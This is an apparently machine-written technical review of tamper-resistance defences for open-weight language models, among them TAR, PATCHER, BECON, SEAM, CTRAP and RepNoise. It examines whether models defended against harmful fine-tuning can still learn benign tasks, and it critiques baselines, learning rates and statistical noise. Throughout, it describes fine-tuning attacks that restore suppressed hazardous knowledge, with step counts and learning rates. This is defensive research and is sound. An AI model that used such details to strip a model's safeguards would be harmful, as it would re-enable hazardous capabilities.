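A permitted-learning term would add more computation to an already compute-intensive procedure. The developers ran TAR on eight A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and every new permitted task would need its own simulated runs. They would also have to guess which tasks future users will care about. Without such a term, any trainability a TAR model keeps is a by-product of its training, and developers can only measure it by testing.

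### The economics test

Tamirisa and colleagues ran their test on finished TAR models. In the first version of the paper, they trained a biosecurity model and a cybersecurity model on economics texts for 800 steps, with 64 text samples per step and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. They then tested the models on high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions from MMLU. In a later version, they tested models defended on biosecurity and chemical security. They kept the learning rate, halved the batch to 32 samples, and gave the length of training as two passes through the text.

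| Defended model | Economics before | Economics after | Hazardous questions before | Hazardous questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, first version | 56.7% | 64.2% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Cybersecurity, first version | 56.8% | 62.2% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Biosecurity, later version | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |

The safeguard survived in all three cases, since accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by at most two points and stayed near the level of guessing. Fine-tuning also raised the models' economics scores by 5.0 to 7.5 points.

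The paper does not give the number of economics questions. The standard MMLU test has 390 in macroeconomics and 238 in microeconomics, so if the developers used all 628, a five-point gain is about 31 more correct answers. With that many questions, chance moves a score of 60% by about two points in either direction. The gains are probably real, but the differences between them are too small to rank the three models.

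The developers conclude that strong tamper resistance "can be compatible with benign model editing". The results support this possibility, because a model that kept its safeguard also got better at economics. In the caption beside the first results, the developers make the stronger claim that TAR models "still preserve benign fine-tunability". Testing that claim requires a comparison with the original model, but they did not measure how well the original model learns economics.

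The published scores fit three possibilities. The biosecurity model had lost 12.4 points on general MMLU subjects. If it had lost about as much on economics, the original model would have scored roughly 69% without fine-tuning, and the defended model would still be about five points behind after 800 steps. Its gain would then be partial recovery from damage the defence had caused. Alternatively, the original model might have started near 57% and reached 64% in 100 steps, in which case the defended model needed eight times as many steps. Or the two models might have learned at the same speed.

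A before-and-after test like this also gives no learning curve. An evaluator can't tell whether the defended model was still improving when training stopped or had levelled off after 50 steps, and so can't determine the slowdown factor or the highest accuracy the model could reach.

The result is harder to generalize because the learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated biosecurity attacks. Undefended models can learn much faster at higher rates, as plain Llama-3.1-8B did in the tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues. Someone who fine-tunes a TAR model at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a common choice, would be using a rate the defence was trained to resist.

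In one attack of 1,000 steps at that learning rate, TAR kept the loss on hazardous text above 7, which means a perplexity of about 1,100. The loss stopped falling after 200 steps, a plateau the developers intended. An honest user would also want to know whether the loss on economics or ordinary biology text plateaus at the attack's learning rate, but a test at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ does not show this.

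Economics is also close to the easiest subject the developers could have picked, because it shares little vocabulary with pathogens, toxins or computer intrusion, and the two exam subjects are at high-school level. The developers left subjects related to these hazards out of the general exam too, so neither benign measure covers the area where Glarou and Jaggi found the largest side effects of their own defence.

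The developers also built a version of TAR that protects the model's refusal of harmful requests. After the main training, they fine-tuned this model for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions to make it more useful. It then scored 6.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 8.1 for the original model. The developers evidently found that the harmless training helped, but the 6.3 was measured after the extra steps, so it doesn't show how much they improved the model.

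### Changes after the first release

The developers published their first code and models on 7 August 2024. On 14 October, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in the project's code repository, *tamper-resistance*, that the harmless instruction-following data had been contaminated. They corrected the data, trained a new biosecurity model called TAR-Bio-v2, and asked evaluators to use it instead of the old one.

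The notice does not describe the contamination. TAR's developers used the affected data in the retain loss and in the simulated attacks that begin with harmless text, so a flaw in it could have affected both the model's general ability and its resistance.

The later version of the paper reports somewhat weaker resistance for the biosecurity model. Average accuracy on hazardous questions after attack rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, even though the attacks now last 500 steps and most of the earlier ones lasted 1,000. General MMLU accuracy is almost unchanged at 54.7%. The economics gain fell from 7.5 points to 5.0, but the defended model started three points higher than in the earlier version and finished half a point higher. The developers also changed the model, the batch size and how they set the training length, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to the corrected data.

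"TAR" refers to more than one set of weights, so a benign fine-tuning score published for the August model does not necessarily hold for TAR-Bio-v2.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed training against a simulated fine-tuner before TAR, in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). Their goal was task blocking, in which the developer trains a model to be hard to adapt to a harmful task but still good at a desired one. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has an inner loop that simulates an attacker learning the harmful task and an outer loop that changes the starting weights so that the attacker's loss stays high.

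Henderson and colleagues ran a small experiment on a BERT-style model, a type of language model used mainly to classify text rather than write it. The harmful task was to identify a person's gender from a short biography, and the desired task was to identify the person's profession. They found that MLAC largely blocked the gender task without harming performance on professions.

The test was demanding in one way: both tasks use the same biographies, so the defence had to separate two kinds of information in the same text, whereas economics and biosecurity barely overlap. But it was easier than the trainability condition in another way, because the researchers chose the desired task before they trained the defence. TAR's economics test is closer to that condition because the developers did not build economics into the training.

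Tamirisa and colleagues took the two-loop structure from this line of work but changed the outer objective. When they maximized the attacker's prediction loss, as MLAC does, the loss rose sharply over the attacker's first few steps but was low for the rest of the run. They also warn that maximizing a prediction loss can make training diverge. Maximizing entropy instead eventually kept the attacker from making progress throughout the run.

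The two objectives could cause different problems for honest users if their effects spread beyond the harmful task. With an MLAC-style model, the loss might jump at the start of training and then recover, which would matter little in a long run but could ruin a short one. With a TAR-style model, the loss might barely change. A single accuracy score at the end of training can't show which of these happened.

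### Newer defences trained on simulated attacks

TAR simulates a fresh attack for every outer update, so longer simulated attacks quickly become expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the change in the weights, $\delta$. For the next 1,000 steps, the developer trains the model on safe answers with the loss

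$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

and then simulates a new attack. The researchers repeat this 15 times with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first term teaches the model to stay safe after the attack has shifted its weights, and the second teaches it to be safe as released. As with TAR, neither term rewards the model for learning a permitted task.

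According to the PATCHER researchers, AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) generates its attacks with a separate network that learns to produce harmful LoRA weights, and the developer trains the model to withstand them.

The PATCHER paper is more informative about permitted tasks than the TAR paper because it includes a baseline, which was the same model after ordinary safety training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 steps on 800 school mathematics problems mixed with 200 harmful examples. At four examples per step, this is eight passes through the data. When they updated all the weights, the PATCHER model scored 29.6% on the mathematics test, and they report that it performed about as well as the baseline across datasets of different sizes. Raising $\alpha$ over most of its range made the model more resistant and left mathematics accuracy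 stable, although at $\alpha = 1$ the model sometimes wrote incoherent text before any fine-tuning.

The PATCHER model did much worse with LoRA, as the table shows. LoRA's rank is the width of the matrices it adds. The researchers also trained Vaccine and Booster models for comparison.

| LoRA rank and learning rate | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16.0% | 29.1% | 8.0% | 16.6% |
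| 32, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.0% | 22.1% | 2.4% | 19.1% |
| 128, $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16.0% | 27.1% | 4.3% | 20.0% |
| 128, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10.4% | 25.4% | 3.6% | 23.0% |

The researchers suggest that a model trained to behave the same when its weights shift may also change little under LoRA's small updates. This would be a drawback of training against simulated attacks, and it is plausible for Booster, which scored at most half the baseline in every row. It is a poor explanation of PATCHER's scores, because the baseline had no such training and still did no better than PATCHER at any setting and far worse at the higher learning rate. LoRA probably learned this task slowly on every version of the model except the one with Vaccine.

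At rank 32, the baseline's accuracy also fell from 16.0% to 9.0% when the learning rate rose, so the training recipe may have suited it badly. A defended model could beat a badly tuned baseline and still have lost some of its trainability. Because a fifth of the training examples were harmful, these scores reflect learning from mixed data rather than purely benign fine-tuning.

The same researchers retrained the refusal version of TAR on their small model and replaced the mathematics problems with general instructions. After fine-tuning, TAR scored 20.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 13.3% for the baseline. On MMLU it scored 27.7%, close to guessing, compared with 35.7% for the baseline. But this version of TAR failed as a defence. After the standard mixed fine-tuning on mathematics, it gave harmful answers to 91.2% of the prompts in one benchmark, compared with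 56.0% for the baseline. This may be partly because the researchers had cut the training to 250 outer updates to match the budgets of the other methods. Its benign scores therefore can't be used to estimate how much a working version of TAR would reduce performance after benign fine-tuning.

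## Comparisons with undefended models: final accuracy under a fixed recipe

The PATCHER experiments follow a design that several other groups use: they put a defended model and a baseline through the same fine-tuning run and compare the final scores. The baseline makes this more informative than TAR's economics test, although the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. The design has three stages:

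1. The researchers apply the defence, usually while they train the model to refuse harmful requests.
2. They fine-tune the defended model and the baseline on the same benign dataset with the same settings. In many runs they replace some of the examples with harmful ones, to imitate a user who hides harmful data in an innocent-looking file.
3. They report fine-tuning accuracy (FA) beside a harmful score, usually the percentage of answers to malicious questions that a classifier labels as harmful.

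Three benign tasks recur in these comparisons. In SST2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In AGNEWS, it sorts news articles into world, sports, business, or science and technology. GSM8K consists of school math problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic.

The settings vary little between papers. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned on 500 examples in batches of 10 for 20 passes, or 1,000 steps. For BECON, Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 examples in batches of 16 for 20 passes, or about 1,250 steps. Both papers used LoRA with rank 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which Yi and colleagues took from the papers on Vaccine and Booster.

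Both groups also set LoRA's alpha parameter to 4. LoRA multiplies the product of its added matrices by alpha divided by the rank, which is one eighth here. Many users choose an alpha at least as large as the rank, so this recipe is gentle. It may never take a step large enough to trigger a defence that works by making large steps unstable.

Outside this group of papers, developers have no shared test. Hossain and colleagues compared the original evaluations of four defences and found that only Vaccine's used SST2.

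### How each defence could affect permitted learning

Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing under the most damaging shift in its embeddings. Fine-tuning on a permitted task also has to change the embeddings, so a model that has learned to ignore such changes might learn the task more slowly. But Vaccine applies the shift only to refusals, so the effect on film reviews or arithmetic could be small.

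With Booster, the developers work on the slope of the harmful loss. They take a trial step in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, and train the model so that the trial step gains little. BECON includes a close relative of this idea. Its trial step has a fixed length $\rho$:

$$\theta_{\text{pert}} = \theta - \rho \, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|}$$

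Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the loss on harmful examples. For a small $\rho$, this loss falls by about $\rho \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H\|$ over the step, so penalizing the fall flattens the slope. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \left( \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{pert}}) \right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on one harmful example and the weight $w_i$ is largest for the examples whose loss changes most. The complete BECON objective is

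$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 \min_k \|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \|g_k\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Each $g_k$ is the average gradient over a group of four harmful examples, and the method uses the last two terms in place of the condition number. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 5 and the other two weights to 0.1. When they removed the last two terms, the model scored within a point of Booster on all three benign tasks, as expected given how similar the two objectives are.

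BECON's objective has no term for harmless text, but RepNoise's does. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, minimize

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha \, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta \, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless examples. The noise term measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful text is from random noise. The ascent term is the loss on harmful text, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. Like TAR's retain loss, the stability term does not directly reward trainability.

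RepNoise also has to change the model's early layers to work. Freezing the first ten layers during RepNoise training left the model at least as easy to retrain on harmful data as an undefended one. Those layers process every text the model reads, so a defence that alters them could plausibly disturb harmless tasks too.

SEAM, CTRAP and SDD tie harmful learning to collapse. SEAM's developers, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, use two gradients: $g_a$ for the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ for the loss on harmless instructions. They train the model to make these point in opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a small step of plain gradient descent down the harmful loss, the loss on harmless text changes by approximately

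$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} \approx -\eta \, g_a^\top g_b$$

which is positive when the gradients oppose each other. The attacker's progress therefore damages the model's general ability. To enlarge the damage, the developers also raise the loss on harmful answers beforehand, so that an attacker has to train for longer.

The formula is symmetrical, so an equal step down the harmless loss changes the harmful loss by the same amount. Benign fine-tuning should therefore reinforce SEAM's safeguard, at least near the released weights, where the approximation holds. The risk is a permitted task whose gradient resembles the harmful one. SEAM's estimate of the harmless gradient comes from 4,000 examples in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and fine-tuning on very different tasks could have a different effect.

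CTRAP's developers simulate one harmful step and train the model so that it would break down after taking it:

$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{alignment}}) + \lambda \, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harmful}}); D_{\text{general}}\right)$$

The collapse loss is low when the model predicts one fixed token, such as "error", whatever the preceding text. Fine-tuning on harmless data should not trigger the collapse, provided the updates do not move the weights in the simulated harmful direction. SDD, which ZiXuan Chen and colleagues published in 2025, had a related aim. Wang and colleagues describe it as making high-quality answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning.

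### What the defences' own tests found

To evaluate RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues chose established, benign text-generation tasks on which the undefended model, Llama-2-7B-chat, scored poorly before training and improved greatly with it. They then trained that model and its RepNoise version for one pass through each dataset and measured word overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

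| Task | Undefended, before | Undefended, after | RepNoise, before | RepNoise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| E2E NLG | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DART | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| CACAPO | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Conversational Weather | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The final scores are practically identical, and both models improved enough to show that they learned something. The treatment in the 2024 immunization paper seemed to block learning on a task about video games. ViGGO is also about video games, so RepNoise avoided a failure seen with that earlier treatment.

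The learning rate also makes this a stronger test than TAR's. The researchers used $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the highest of the three rates in their main harmful fine-tuning tests. At that rate, 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's average harmfulness to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the RepNoise model's to only 0.12. The defended model could therefore learn five harmless tasks at the same learning rate at which it resisted harmful training. All five tasks involve structured data, though, so they provide little evidence of how well the model can learn permitted subjects close to the harmful ones.

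Benign training may have weakened the defence in one case. After the CACAPO run, an attack with 1,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ raised the RepNoise model's harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack without benign training first.

Yi and colleagues report that the CTRAP defence preserves performance on benign tasks. They also plot the loss on harmful test data and the collapse loss during purely benign fine-tuning, and both stay stable. This is evidence that benign fine-tuning does not trigger the trap, but neither loss measures how well the model learns the permitted task. They say the collapse loss rises when harmful training triggers the trap, but by their formula it should fall as the model collapses into repeating one token, so they may have plotted it with the opposite sign.

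SEAM's developers and BECON's developers both published accuracy on the three common tasks, using Llama-2-7B and an undefended baseline.

| Task | Undefended (SEAM tests) | SEAM | Undefended (BECON tests) | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 93.90% | 93.50% |
| AGNEWS | 90.0% | 89.7% | 84.10% | 88.47% |
| GSM8K | 18.8% | 17.3% | 18.17% | 15.97% |

Wang and colleagues, who followed the Vaccine researchers' setting, conclude that SEAM matches or outperforms the undefended model. That fairly describes the results on sentiment and news topics, but on mathematics the SEAM model finished 1.5 points lower. With 1,000 test problems, as Yi and colleagues used, a score near 18% typically varies by about 1.2 points in either direction by chance, so this gap alone is weak evidence of a real loss. BECON's 2.2-point gap is in the same direction, which makes a small real loss on mathematics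 more plausible.

The undefended scores on AGNEWS differ by almost six points between the two laboratories, more than either defence changed the score. Both laboratories used a Llama-2-7B model, but the details of training and testing evidently affected the scores more than the defences did.

Wang and colleagues also tested benign fine-tuning close to the restricted subject. They trained both models with LoRA on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, making three passes through the data, and then measured how often each model refused safe requests in a separate test. The SEAM model's rate of wrong refusals fell from 16% to 8%, and the undefended model's from 24% to 14%. The SEAM model still refused 98% of unsafe requests afterwards, compared with 90% for the undefended model, which fits the prediction that harmless training reinforces the safeguard. But the test measures only whether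 the model learned when to answer, and a biology teacher would also want to know whether it can learn new facts.

### SST2 hardly separates the methods

Nguyen and colleagues published a much larger set of comparisons in which 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. They trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B with each of five methods: ordinary safety training, Vaccine, Booster, BECON, and Lisa, a defence that needs control over the fine-tuning. Fourteen of the 15 SST2 scores were between 92% and 95%, and the other was 91.71%.

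In the same 15 runs, the harmful score ranged from 3.3% to 51.7%. The most harmful model, Gemma-2-9B with Vaccine, labelled 94.50% of the reviews correctly. The BECON version of Gemma labelled 94.42% correctly, with a harmful score of 16.21%. The researchers also adapted the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues to Llama-2-7B. The resulting model reached 93.58% on SST2, the highest score for Llama-2-7B in these mixed-data runs, but the method gave no protection.

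The SST2 test set is also small. Yi and colleagues tested on 872 sentences, which gives a score of 93% a standard error of almost one percentage point. Many differences between methods are no larger than that. SST2 can expose a defence that prevents learning altogether, since guessing would score about 50%, but it is a poor way to rank defences that leave the model working, because classifying film reviews as positive or negative is easy for any modern language model.

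AGNEWS is only slightly better, with all 15 scores between 82% and 87%. GSM8K varies much more, from 9% to 69% across the 15 runs and by up to seven points between methods on the same model. It is also the only one of the three tasks that needs multi-step reasoning, so it is the most useful for detecting a loss of trainability.

### One BECON model, two baselines

Nguyen and colleagues compared BECON with two baselines on GSM8K data containing no harmful examples. The BECON model scored 15.97% in both comparisons, 2.2 points below a "non-immunized" model and 3.7 points above a model with ordinary safety training. Because the BECON score is identical to two decimal places, both comparisons probably use the same BECON runs.

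Before fine-tuning the safety-trained baseline on mathematics, the researchers trained it on harmful requests paired with safe answers, for 20 passes at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, 50 times the rate they later used for mathematics. They describe no preparation for the non-immunized model, which they call "the base model" in their discussion, so it is presumably Llama-2-7B as its developer released it. The table adds the scores for Vaccine and Booster on the same clean data.

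| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Compared with non-immunized (points) | Compared with ordinary safety training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-immunized | 18.17% | – | +5.94 |
| Ordinary safety training | 12.23% | −5.94 | – |
| Vaccine | 12.27% | −5.90 | +0.04 |
| Booster | 16.53% | −1.64 | +4.30 |
| BECON | 15.97% | −2.20 | +3.74 |

On this reading, ordinary safety training lowered the model's mathematics accuracy by almost six points, and BECON's extra terms prevented more than half of that drop. Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things.

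A developer who has already decided to train the model on refusals should compare BECON with the safety-trained baseline. Both models have had refusal training, so the difference between them is the effect of BECON's other components, which is a gain in accuracy. Someone choosing between the original Llama-2-7B and the BECON version would use the non-immunized baseline and find a small drop in accuracy. The trainability condition compares a defended model with the same model without the defence, so the right baseline depends on whether refusal training counts as part of the defence. BECON's objective includes the refusal loss, which is a good reason to count it and to treat the non-immunized model as the stricter test.

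The safety-trained baseline may also be weaker than what a developer would use in practice. Its safety data consisted entirely of harmful requests with safe answers. Yi and colleagues added 5,000 ordinary helpful conversations to their safety data to keep the model from learning to refuse every kind of question. A developer who did the same would probably lose fewer than six points on mathematics, which would shrink BECON's advantage over ordinary safety training.

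The evidence for BECON's gain over ordinary safety training is firmer than the evidence for its loss against the non-immunized model. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the comparison with safety training over three random seeds and repeated it with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the data. BECON led by 3.7 to 5.0 points at every proportion. The loss against the non-immunized model is about 22 problems in 1,000, and the researchers report a single seed for the group of experiments that includes it. For Gemma and Qwen models, their accuracy tables include only the safety-trained baseline, so readers cannot tell whether BECON reduces accuracy relative to the released model.

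### Why some defended models beat their baseline

Booster and BECON both score higher on GSM8K than ordinary safety training in every model for which Nguyen and colleagues report all three methods. These runs use the mixed data, which contains 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.90% | 16.27% | 15.43% |
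| Gemma-2-9B | 56.73% | 58.97% | 58.07% |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.66% | 68.63% | 67.93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.53% | 70.80% | 69.57% |

The published explanations are limited. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that Booster beats BECON here because they used one set of hyperparameters for all three datasets, which may not suit mathematics. They don't explain why both methods beat ordinary safety training. Wang and colleagues interpret SEAM's scores as a sign that the defence barely interferes with benign learning, which could explain equal scores but not higher ones.

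One conjecture is that the extra terms limit the damage from refusal training. A model that trains for 20 passes on refusals alone may lose some of its general ability, and any additional objective that competes with the refusals could reduce that damage. BECON's ablation on Llama-2-7B is consistent with this. Adding the condition-number terms to ordinary safety training raised mathematics accuracy by 4.1 points, adding the plateau term raised it by 4.2, and adding both raised it by only 4.5. The two kinds of term are different but gave almost the same gain, and combining them added little, which suggests that they repair the same damage.

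Repair can't explain the result on AGNEWS, where BECON beat the non-immunized model by 4.4 points. Chance is also unlikely, since AGNEWS accuracy varied by less than a point between seeds in the tests that reported the spread. The baseline may have been undertrained, since the undefended model in the SEAM tests reached 90.0% on the same task. A defended model with somewhat sharper curvature could learn faster than its baseline at a low learning rate, as in the two-parameter example in the theory section, and be further along when training stopped.

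The scoring may also contribute. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches one of the category labels. Training on thousands of instructions during the defence could teach a model to keep to the expected format, so part of the gain might come from better formatting instead of better classification. Both explanations are conjecture, but comparing the two models' wrong answers would test this one.

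An advantage over the baseline may also not carry over to other models. Booster raised mathematics accuracy by about half with Llama-2-7B, but halved it in the PATCHER tests, which used the same LoRA rank, learning rate and share of harmful data on a much smaller model. Differences in model size, safety data or implementation could explain the conflicting results.

### What a single recipe cannot show

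Final accuracy does not measure how quickly a model learns. If the undefended model reaches its final SST2 accuracy after 100 steps, a defended model could take twelve times as long to reach the same accuracy and still finish within the 1,250 steps of the BECON recipe. That slowdown might make the defended model unusable for someone with 100 labelled examples and little computing power. The RepNoise test has the same limitation, although its single pass through the data gives a slower model less time to catch up than BECON's 20 passes.

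On a hard task, a fixed recipe can make a delay in learning look like a permanent loss. The 2.2-point gap between BECON and the non-immunized model on GSM8K could be either a permanent loss or a delay that a few hundred more steps would remove. As with TAR's economics test, we have no learning curve to distinguish the two.

The recipe also limits the accuracy any model can reach. The PATCHER model, for example, scored much lower on school mathematics with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. If LoRA keeps both the defended model and its baseline far below the accuracy they could otherwise reach, researchers may not notice that the defence has lowered the defended model's maximum.

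The largest gap is in the learning rate, which both groups explored more widely for harmful fine-tuning than for benign fine-tuning. For harmful fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues varied the rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and the number of passes from 5 to 100, but they tested benign fine-tuning only at $10^{-5}$. Wang and colleagues varied the harmful learning rate tenfold and reported one set of benign scores.

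After training on harmful examples alone, the BECON model's harmful score was 1.00% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 34.33% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The benign scores come from the lower rate, where the defence holds almost perfectly. They don't show whether the defended model will learn mathematics faster, fall further behind the baseline or diverge if an honest user picks the higher rate to save time.

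## Learning-rate sweeps: slow starts, divergence and unstable runs

In a learning-rate sweep, an evaluator trains fresh copies of a defended model and its undefended baseline on the same data at several learning rates. Several rates are needed because the defended model can learn too slowly at one rate, match its baseline at another and diverge at a third.

A defence can shift the range of workable learning rates or narrow it. If the range shifts, for example from between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$ to between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, a user who knows this can raise the rate. If the range narrows far enough, no rate works, as happens with SpecDef at large multipliers. A test at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ alone could not distinguish a shifted range from a narrowed one, because both models would fail it.

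Comparisons between a defended model and its baseline can change with the learning rate, even when only two rates are tested. In the PATCHER experiments with rank-32 LoRA, for example, the defended model practically tied with its baseline on school mathematics at the lower rate but scored more than twice as high as the baseline at the higher one.

### A sweep across nine defended models

In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues tested relearning, which is fine-tuning that brings back knowledge a safeguard had suppressed. They fine-tuned nine defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology text at five learning rates, with three random seeds per rate. They counted the steps until the model passed 60% on the WMDP biology questions, and stopped unsuccessful runs at about 510 steps. Several of the nine defenses, including ELM, NPO and GradDiff, are unlearning methods, which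 train a finished model to lose particular knowledge.

The table gives the average steps to target for six of the nine and for the undefended model. The first row gives each model's starting score.

| Learning rate | Undefended | ELM | RMU | RepNoise | NPO | GradDiff | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 48.2% | 20.4% | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% | 22.7% | 29.0% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 93 | 120 | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |
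| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 30 | 33 | 40 | 40 | 66 | 223 | 126 |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 46 | 90 | 76 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 66 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10 | 20 | 23 | 33 | 46 | 50 | 66 |

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, seven of the nine defended models never reached the target. At $10^{-5}$, all nine did, each in 70 steps or fewer on average. Testing only the lowest rate would therefore suggest that most of these defences work, even though none of them stops relearning at $10^{-5}$. On a permitted task, testing only at $10^{-6}$ could make a model look untrainable when it only needs a higher rate.

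Dividing by the undefended model's steps gives the slowdown factors.

| Learning rate | ELM | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.3 | more than 5.5 | more than 5.5 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.6 |

RMU and TAR look equally slow at the lowest learning rate, but at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ RMU is almost as fast as the undefended model, while TAR still needs four times as many steps.

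TAR's slowdown factors at the four higher rates range from 3.3 to 6.6, but these differences may not be real. The published counts are all consistent with averages of multiples of ten, so the researchers presumably tested the models every ten steps. A model recorded as passing 60% at step 10 might have passed it at step 3. At $10^{-5}$, TAR's true factor could therefore be anywhere from just under 3 to almost 7. The sweep supports the claim that TAR slows relearning several times over, but it is too coarse to show how the slowdown changes with the rate.

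The step limit also makes the lowest rate hard to interpret. With AdamW, each weight moves by very roughly the learning rate at every step, so steps multiplied by rate is a crude measure of how far the weights have moved. For TAR this product is almost constant at the three middle rates: $6.3 \times 10^{-4}$, $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ and $6.6 \times 10^{-4}$. Moving the weights as far at $10^{-6}$ would take about 630 steps, but the runs stopped at 510. By then TAR had only risen from 29.0% to 30.7%, so nearly all its learning would have had to happen in the remaining 120 or so steps. The runs were too short to show whether TAR learns slowly at this rate or not at all, which matters a lot to a user who wants to train gently.

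The models also started from different scores. To reach 60%, the undefended model had to gain about 12 points and TAR had to gain 31. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this could confound the comparison, and reply that the earlier defences all reach the target eventually, whatever their starting score. That shows every model could reach the target, but it doesn't make the step counts comparable. ELM is better evidence that a low starting score can't by itself account for TAR's slowdown, because ELM started lowest, at 20.4%, and still needed at most twice as many steps as the undefended model.

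Glarou and Jaggi found similar evidence when they pretrained two versions of a 113-million-parameter model that differed in whether ordinary training and suppression shared the optimizer's running statistics. Before fine-tuning, the loss on medical text was higher than the unfiltered model's by 0.75 with separate statistics and by 13.83 with shared ones. Yet the two versions needed almost the same amount of medical fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model, respectively 1.93 and 1.79 times as much as a model with filtering alone. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps.

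All these results are for fine-tuning on the subject that the defence restricts. TAR's developers trained it against simulated attacks that used this kind of text, so it may well slow fine-tuning on economics or customer emails much less. The sweep shows how strongly a measured slowdown can depend on the learning rate, but it can't be used to estimate the slowdown on a permitted task.

### When the undefended model does not learn either

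A defended model's failure at some learning rate means little if its baseline also fails at that rate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dual-use biology. Their strong filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They trained the filtered models on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, so the unfiltered model is a well-matched baseline.

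Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their sweep but give no results for it at the three lowest rates. At $10^{-5}$, it had reached 47.6% when the run stopped, and at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ it passed 60% after about 126 steps. The researchers note that the unfiltered model has a learning-rate floor at about $10^{-5}$, below which training has no useful effect. Failure below that floor is therefore not evidence that the filter resists training, and the result at $10^{-5}$ is ambiguous because that rate is at the very edge of the range that works for the unfiltered model.

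Dividing the filtered model's 126 steps by the 10 steps of undefended Llama-3.1-8B would also be misleading, because the two models differ in architecture and pretraining data. Llama learned at $10^{-6}$, at least ten times lower than the lowest rate at which the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model learned. A learning rate that suits one undefended model can therefore be useless for another.

There is reason to expect filtered models to fine-tune normally on subjects far from biology, because filtering changes the training data but does not sharpen the loss or train the model to resist updates. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology, but they measured this before fine-tuning.

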